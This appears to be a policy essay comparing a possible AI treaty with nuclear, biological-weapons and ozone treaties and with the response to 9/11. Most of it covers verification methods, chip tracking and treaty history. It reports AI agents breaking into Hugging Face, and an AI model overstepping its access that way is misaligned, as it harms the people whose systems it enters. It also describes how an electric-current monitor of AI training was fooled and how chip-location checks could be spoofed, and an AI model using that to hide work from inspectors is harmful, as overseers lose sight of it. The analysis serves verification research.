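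Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can point to a good record. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Inspections make cheating harder to hide, but they have not always worked. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member in the 1980s, and North Korea separated plutonium before it left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

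Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the treaty's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Countries that never wanted nuclear weapons give up nothing by joining, so a simple comparison between members and non-members would be misleading. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, and compared members with otherwise similar non-members in the same year. In any year, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, against 1.14% for a member. If those chances held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue the bomb at some point, compared with about one member in nine.

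CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Governments that want the bomb have every reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ in the most important respect, whether they want the bomb. Researchers also have few cases to work with, and nobody is sure when some secret programmes started or ended, so reclassifying a handful of them can change a study's result. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

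Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between the countries that joined the treaty and those that didn't would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Smaller differences could still exaggerate the treaty's effect, because the countries least interested in the bomb were probably the keenest to join. The treaty probably restrained some governments, but by less than the nearly sixfold gap between the two figures suggests.

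### The end of the limits

The system of arms control treaties began to break down long before 2026. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

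New START also allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required them to exchange data twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, although both countries said they would respect the limits. American officials soon knew less about Russia's forces, and in their compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

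In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, without inspections. Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

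Trump called New START a "bad deal" and said he wanted a modernised treaty. His officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's short-range weapons or China. According to the Los Angeles Times, China has gone from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. It refuses to negotiate limits because its arsenal is still much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. The American complaint about China is reasonable, but the United States could have accepted Putin's offer and kept a limit in place while it approached Beijing. The Russian newspaper Kommersant made a version of this argument in the headline *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), or "How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good".

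Some contact survived the treaty's expiry. American and Russian officials agreed in Abu Dhabi that arms talks should start soon, and their armed forces restored a high-level link that they had suspended in 2021. After the treaty lapsed, the United States also proposed talks among several nuclear powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Yet in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks with Washington should already have begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both countries seemed ready to deploy more weapons, even if they eventually reached a new agreement.

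Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint declaration repeated the sentence Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in Geneva and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

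Endorsements of the sentence have been a mixed guide to what leaders do next. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty two years after adopting it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began making nuclear threats. American and Soviet negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva for eight months when their leaders endorsed the sentence in 1985, whereas the three governments had no negotiations under way in November 2026.

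## How far nuclear and other treaties resemble an AI treaty

The missile treaties limited objects that each side could find and count. Most proposals for an AI treaty would count advanced chips, because superintelligence itself can't be counted. How much leaders can learn from nuclear history about such a treaty depends on how closely chips resemble uranium and missiles, and on whether leaders fear AI as they came to fear nuclear war.

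### Chips and uranium

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can make. Advocates of an AI treaty see advanced chips as a similar bottleneck. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, in addition to the Dutch and Taiwanese bottlenecks in making the chips themselves. They think that inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

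Critics object that chips are hard to find once they have left the factory, and that millions already have. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but could match only 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search of public sources. Intelligence agencies could probably do better, but a treaty would still begin with many chips missing.

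Nuclear material is also easier for inspectors to monitor than chips, because the amount needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. The number of chips that dangerous AI requires isn't fixed in this way, and it falls as algorithms improve.

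A trained model is also a file, and no company can prove that it has deleted every copy, whereas inspectors could watch the superpowers destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Hatz cites a 2024 study in which Girish Sastry and colleagues warned that the release of a trained model has no real nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Advocates reply that a copy is useless without chips to run it. That argument holds for running millions of agents, but a single copy needs far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. An AI treaty could therefore prevent the next model much more easily than it could withdraw an existing one, which makes it more like a ban on nuclear tests than a disarmament treaty.

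### Private companies and the forbidden line

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, while private companies lead AI development. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, worry that companies competing for an advantage will undervalue national interests. Companies can also lobby against restrictions. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia led a campaign in 2025 that removed a bill on chip sales from the annual American defence act. But a year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three other restrictions in the next act.

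Private ownership need not prevent inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the convention with the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the strongest precedents for controlling compute. But chemical companies earned their money from fertiliser, plastics and medicines, not nerve gas, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid the product that several leading AI companies are trying to build.

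Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, and a laboratory can measure the difference. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can yet distinguish a harmful AI model from a safe one, because researchers cannot examine a model's internal workings and agree on whether it will cause harm.

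Advocates of an AI treaty use the amount of computation in a training run as a substitute for measuring danger directly. Inspectors can measure computation, at least in principle, but it is a rough guide to danger. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with an outright limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A government that dislikes the treaty will find it easy to dispute the number when people who all want strict controls disagree by a factor of a thousand.

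### A danger that not everyone accepts

Nuclear deterrence works by frightening the people who could order an attack. Threats can deter a government from building a dangerous AI, but they may not deter an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of losing control gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but each government may trust its own developers and expect only the other side to have an accident.

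The superpowers cooperated to prevent nuclear accidents, but with difficulty. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. Sharing complex methods required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI safety methods are likely to be among the harder ones to share, since explaining how to control a model often means explaining how it works.

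After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt that nuclear weapons worked. Many of the scholars Hatz reviews see no comparable consensus on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues, however, that the main governments largely agree that advanced AI could pose serious national security challenges. But a government can believe that and conclude that it must build the most powerful AI first. A halt would require leaders to agree that the technology might escape its builders' control. Hiroshima's importance is also easy to exaggerate, because the first plan for international control had failed by the end of 1946.

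Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They think an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares the present with the years around 1960 and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. But conditions are less favorable now in one respect, because American and Soviet leaders knew by the early 1960s that the other side's missiles could destroy their cities, whereas the United States and China are equally vulnerable to runaway AI only if a disputed theory is correct.

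### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size would take about 700,000 chip-hours. The table shows how long different data centres would need at that rate and how easily outsiders could find them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

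| H100 chips | Power | How easy it is to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Satellites can usually spot the cooling plant unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or hospital's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside | 10 months | 800 years |

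Satellites would therefore help a great deal in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷, but much less with one of 10²⁴. The 10 MW boundary comes from a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed the four smaller ones. Electricity records could narrow the search, but a steady load of 10 MW might also be a factory, a hospital campus or one of at least 137 American cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the local power company's cooperation to see the records, and a cheating government could block it.

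*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes concentrating on tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would start with a registry listing the owner and location of every advanced chip. No such registry exists. American exporters file shipping records, and some foreign data centres with special approval must keep inventories and report on them twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it still has.

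Inspectors would then confirm that the chips were at their registered locations. A trusted server can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km, because the signal travels both ways. Measurements from several servers narrow down the location, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size.

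The method can fail. A chip in a warehouse cannot reply, and an owner can delay a reply to obscure the chip's location. A thief who extracted a chip's secret identifying code could send replies in its place from another country. The American chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

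The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills cleared for the American defence act, would require exported chips to have some security mechanism against smuggling. It was not yet law in early December 2026. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location signals are only one of several options in the version a House committee passed. Another is "periodic" inspection, which might give a smuggler time to prepare. The act would also be a one-sided basis for a treaty, because the American government would learn where exported chips were but the Chinese government would learn nothing about chips in the United States.

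Physical inspections need no new technology. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors say the men fooled inspectors with replica servers that did not work but carried the right labels. Inspectors could detect such replicas by switching the machines on. They could also choose chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby embassy, although nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls.

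Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. Under one proposal, each data centre would keep a record of its jobs, and inspectors would check that the unaccounted-for time was too short for a forbidden job. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes just under 1% of them. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time. To test the records, they could repeat part of a declared job and compare the results. This would require a computing centre that both countries trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

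Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that used power, network traffic and similar data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy on one set of records. Training is much harder to recognise when the operator tries to disguise it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into one Nvidia chip during permitted work, then had a program flag any recordings that looked different. The program caught at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained forbidden training, including training hidden in five different ways.

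This is one of the most encouraging results so far, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor was also easy to sabotage. Kimpson set the alarm's sensitivity using half an hour of supposedly permitted work. When he added 90 seconds of training to that work, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

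A cruder method is to make large training runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. A single group of 128 H100s would take more than seven months to perform 10²⁴ operations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a design, that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips so that inspectors could check it later.

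Inspectors would also rely on interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart expect these to work well because insiders can reveal almost any kind of violation, including research that needs few chips. But an engineer who reports a secret government project in China risks far more than one who resigns from an American company, so these methods would probably expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating.

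All these checks become harder as researchers find ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues expect the computation needed to fall by a factor of three each year. After two years, 1,000 H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴-operation model in about three days, and 100 could do it in a month. At that rate, even a model that needs 10²⁷ operations now would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres would fail first. Monitoring of chips already in the registry would work for longer, because inspectors would know where they were.

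### An atomic energy agency for AI

An AI treaty would need inspectors. In 2023 academics, companies, the UN secretary-general and others called for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how the IAEA works. Governments declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the quantities, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could apply a similar routine to chips, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to shared computing power.

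Critics say that governments do not agree about the danger, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers the last criticism by citing the agency's record of building consensus on inspections and detecting violations. But the agency also failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, which Avellar and Grunewald partly blame on its early reliance on routine visits. The agency has since drawn on much broader information about each country, and an AI agency would be wise to do so from the start.

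A more serious weakness of the comparison with the IAEA is that the agency mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons. It never policed the American and Soviet arsenals, which the two countries checked between themselves under their missile treaties. An AI agency would have to inspect the two strongest AI powers first, and if it found a violation, either could veto action in the Security Council. The missile treaties are therefore a better model for the central agreement between the United States and China, and the IAEA for bringing in other countries later.

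Even a modest agency would need far more money and expertise than governments now devote to the task. Ferguson puts the budget of the US government's centre for testing AI at $10 million, less than a top company may pay one senior researcher.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Three years later both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

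The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

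Biological weapons and AI pose similar problems for a treaty. Biologists use many of the same microbes, equipment and skills for vaccines and for weapons, so the Biological Weapons Convention had to define what it banned largely by purpose. A weapons laboratory can also fit inside an ordinary building, as a dangerous AI project might if computing needs kept falling. The Soviet case shows how long a government can hide a huge weapons programme from outsiders. It took 17 years for a senior insider to come forward, which is a warning against relying on whistleblowers.

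Mistrust helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. An unverified AI ban could fail in the same way if each government assumed that the other had a secret project. The temptation to cheat would also be stronger, because a government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have no substitute for it, whereas Nixon could give up biological weapons with little loss of security because the United States had nuclear ones.

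Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection rules, arguing that they would expose defence research and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between inspection and secrecy therefore applies to laboratories as well as military bases, and would probably apply to data centres.

### The Montreal Protocol

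The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent here for leaders acting on a disputed danger. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. Ronald Reagan backed strong cuts in CFCs although some of his own officials objected.

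The politics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements, and CFCs were a small part of its business. Countries that joined could restrict trade with those that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

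AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies control the supply of an essential product, in this case chips. Substitutes are a weaker parallel. Hospitals and factories could use specialised AI instead of superintelligence, but a company whose investors hope for a machine that can do every job would not see that as an equal replacement. The security risks also differ, because no country could use CFCs to dominate the others. A government that gave up CFCs early lost only a little money, but one that gave up advanced AI early might fear for its security.

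Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect than cheating on an AI treaty would be. CFCs can be measured in the air of neighboring countries, but a forbidden training run releases nothing that a foreign monitoring station could collect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

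The protocol also became stricter. It originally required countries only to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but amendments required rich countries to phase them out completely by 1996. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already covered by the treaty by a two-thirds vote, without ratifying a new treaty. Members of an AI agreement would need a similar power to lower its limits as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues allow for this in their draft, although every reduction would bring more chips and more companies under inspection.

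### Which lessons carry over

The most useful nuclear lesson is to limit things inspectors can count. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which Hatz reviews, concludes that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided governments concentrate on chips and prepare early. Later technical work mostly supports this for large data centres. It is much less reassuring about sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, where an AI treaty would start to resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. A chip-based agreement is therefore likely to work best in its first few years, and leaders would need to use that time to find a safer way to build AI or a better way to detect it.

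The Montreal Protocol weakens the claim that leaders act only after a disaster, but the conditions that made it easy to act are mostly missing for AI. The protocol is useful for designing a treaty that can be changed later, but not much help in predicting whether the United States and China would sign one.

Governments can also develop ways to check an agreement before they are ready to negotiate it. Around 1960, when nobody could reliably tell a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake, the United States began paying for a worldwide network of seismometers, and the research later helped governments monitor limits on testing. Scher and Thiergart say that most methods for checking an AI treaty, apart from physical inspections, still need years of research. If the United States and China start that work only after their leaders agree to a deal, they will have to either admit foreign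 inspectors to their data centres or trust each other to comply for the first years.

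## What the comparison with 9/11 shows

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. Some people who fear AI cite the attacks as proof that leaders ignore warnings. Others hope that an AI disaster would bring rival governments together, as the attacks briefly did, while sceptics expect it to produce rash policies. These claims need to be tested separately, because leaders could ignore a warning and still cooperate well after a disaster, or cooperate on a bad policy.

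### Ignored warnings

According to The Indian Express, Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told NBC in September 2026 that signs of AI systems acting on their own deserved to be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before 9/11. Jen Easterly, who worked in counterterrorism before running the American government's cyber-defence agency from 2021 to 2025, had made the comparison in The New York Times in August, in an article that also ran in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She argues that institutions often have the evidence of a coming disaster but fail to put it together in time.

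*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes the warnings American officials had in 2001. Between 20 January and 10 September, the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. On 28 June Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that a major attack was likely in July. On 6 August President George W. Bush received a briefing article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the first that year about a possible attack inside the country.

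The US government responded much better abroad than at home. It closed its embassy in Yemen, moved warships out of Bahrain and worked with foreign governments against al-Qaeda cells in operations spanning 20 countries. Domestic agencies had no plan for such a threat, and nobody told them to make one. In late August an FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for one of the future hijackers, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

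The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) blames failures of imagination, policy, capability and management, but some officials had imagined almost exactly what happened. In 1999 aviation analysts listed a suicide hijacking among al-Qaeda's options, but thought it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for a war in Korea.

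Officials had not settled how much al-Qaeda mattered. It had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and some officials saw it as a nuisance. A week before the attacks, Clarke was asking, "Is al Qida a big deal?" Presidents Clinton and Bush told the 9/11 Commission that they had known bin Laden was dangerous, but the commissioners doubted that either president understood how many people bin Laden might kill, or how soon. A president could underestimate AI in the same way, and this is the closest parallel between the two cases. According to The New York Review of Books, the commissioners avoided blaming individuals so that they could reach a unanimous verdict. The failure was partly a choice of priorities, and "failure of imagination" is a gentle description of it.

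Hindsight makes the warnings of 2001 look clearer than they were. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, distinguished signals, which point to the real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. The 9/11 Commission quotes her observation that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorism. If only one warning in 10,000 were true, an analyst who dismissed 99% of the false ones would still be left with about 100 false warnings for each true one. Even afterwards, the commissioners could not say for certain that the dramatic reports of that summer concerned the 9/11 plot.

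Easterly's other examples are the Challenger shuttle, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima nuclear accident. All of them ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often similar warnings come to nothing. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived. Easterly accepts that many warnings do not justify drastic action. According to IANS's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is ‘fraying’*, Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, told a hearing in May 2026 that the country was in a "blinking red situation" because of AI, quantum computing, cyberwarfare, drones and rivalry between great powers. A president who receives such a broad warning still has to decide which threat to deal with first.

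Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, draws the opposite of the usual lesson. He was researching terrorism as a student at the time, and says that officials had imagined too many threats, especially attacks with computers and germs, and did not know which to focus on. The 9/11 Commission's findings partly support him. Intelligence agencies applied their rigorous methods for avoiding surprise attacks to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not regularly to its other plans. Still, the worry about germs had some basis, since letters containing anthrax killed five Americans within weeks of 9/11. And if experts did focus on the wrong danger in 2001, that is a reason to check expert warnings about AI carefully, but it does not show that those warnings are false.

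Al-Qaeda's plot was secret, but AI developers have published accounts of their own systems' misbehaviour. Experts who read the same accounts disagree about what they imply for much more powerful systems, so more intelligence-gathering would do less to settle the question than it might have done in 2001. It would still help, since companies don't publish everything. Easterly proposes a council of AI developers and security officials that would meet weekly, identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents, and report to one senior White House official. This is a sensible response to ambiguous evidence because little would be lost if the warnings proved wrong. It would be much more useful to a president who wanted to know about the danger than to one who had already dismissed it.

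### A shock that unites rivals

Harris also has a theory of how the race could end. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he says the race changes once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, expresses a similar hope that a shared instinct for self-preservation will make cooperation possible. In game theory terms, a shock might turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by raising both leaders' estimates of the danger.

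Rival governments cooperated after 9/11. Vladimir Putin was among the first foreign leaders to phone. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, later recalled him saying that Russia had cancelled a military exercise so that neither side would misread the other while American forces were on alert. China, whose fighter had collided with an American spy plane five months earlier, voted with the United States in the Security Council. But the cooperation soon ran into older disagreements.

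| Date | What the powers did |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2001 | The Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence |
| 24 September 2001 | Putin offered intelligence and the use of Russian airspace for humanitarian flights, and accepted an American military presence in Central Asia |
| 28 September 2001 | The Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to block money and shelter for terrorists |
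| 13 December 2001 | Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, over Russian objections |
| May 2002 | Bush and Putin signed a treaty to reduce deployed warheads, with no inspection system of its own |
| March 2003 | The United States and Britain invaded Iraq despite opposition from Russia, China and France |

Resolution 1373 is the most encouraging precedent here for a quick deal between leaders. The UN Security Council adopted it 17 days after the attacks, and it bound every member of the United Nations without each country having to ratify a treaty. In 2004 the Council used the same method to require governments to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. After a serious attack using AI, the United States and China might well back a similar resolution on dangerous models.

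But these resolutions told governments to control private groups that most of them already wanted to stop. Putin was fighting Islamist rebels in Chechnya, and China's leaders feared separatists in Xinjiang, so both gained from a worldwide campaign against terrorism. Neither had to give up a weapon or accept a weaker position. Three months after the attacks, Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty restricting missile defences, because he wanted to build them. A limit on superintelligence would resemble that treaty more than Resolution 1373, because it would restrain the great powers themselves.

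Al-Qaeda was also an enemy outside all the great powers, whereas a runaway AI would probably come from an American or Chinese company. The other government might blame its rival or suspect a deliberate attack. OpenAI apparently took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If AI agents had attacked a Chinese power grid instead, the two presidents might have had to manage a crisis for days before anyone could say who was responsible.

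The unity of 2001 did not last. A common enemy had drawn attention away from the rivalry between the great powers without ending it. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) names competition with China and Russia as one of the most important changes in American security since the original inquiry. It also reports an argument that the focus on terrorism gave the government "tunnel vision" and made it easier for China and Russia to spy.

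### A shock that produces bad policy

Three days after 9/11, Congress authorised President Bush to use force against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who had sheltered them. Only one member of Congress voted against it. Later presidents relied on the same law for operations in many countries, sometimes against groups that had played no part in the attacks. In October Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Intelligence officials later used it to justify collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported finding no case in which that programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

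Invading Iraq was the worst of these decisions. The 9/11 Commission's report already has a section on "the question of Iraq" in its chapter on the government's first response to the attacks. Bush's officials argued that after such an attack they could not risk letting Saddam Hussein pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Investigators found no stockpiles of these weapons and no operational partnership between his government and al-Qaeda. The war killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

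Other reforms seem to have worked. The House Intelligence Committee credits changes in how agencies share information with helping to prevent another attack on the same scale, although it adds that luck, alert citizens and foreign police also stopped plots. Former intelligence officials similarly told DiMolfetta (2026), in *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats*, that the country was better at disrupting plots but still struggling with the downsides. So a frightened government can make useful changes and terrible mistakes at the same time. The information-sharing reforms addressed a failure that investigators had documented, whereas officials argued for invading Iraq because of a connection they presumed.

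### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind describes the reasoning behind some of these decisions in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

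This resembles the argument that even a small chance of human extinction should move governments to act. A simple calculation shows how similar the two arguments are. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the full cost of the precaution, including any new dangers it creates. Suppose that L is 1,000, C is 50 and the precaution removes half the risk. When p is 1%, the precaution saves 5 on average, so it is a bad bargain. Cheney's rule replaces 1% with 100%, which raises the apparent saving to 500 and makes it look like an excellent one. With the true figures, the precaution is worth taking only if p is above 10%.

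Suppose that the disaster is human extinction and L is 100,000. Even at a probability of 1%, the precaution saves 500. Someone who thinks extinction is that much worse therefore reaches Cheney's conclusion without pretending that an unlikely event is certain. The mathematics is sound, but a large enough L can justify almost anything. An official who considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction can use the same reasoning to justify a race, and another official can use it to justify bombing a data centre. Advocates of the Iraq war concentrated on the danger of doing nothing and badly underestimated C.

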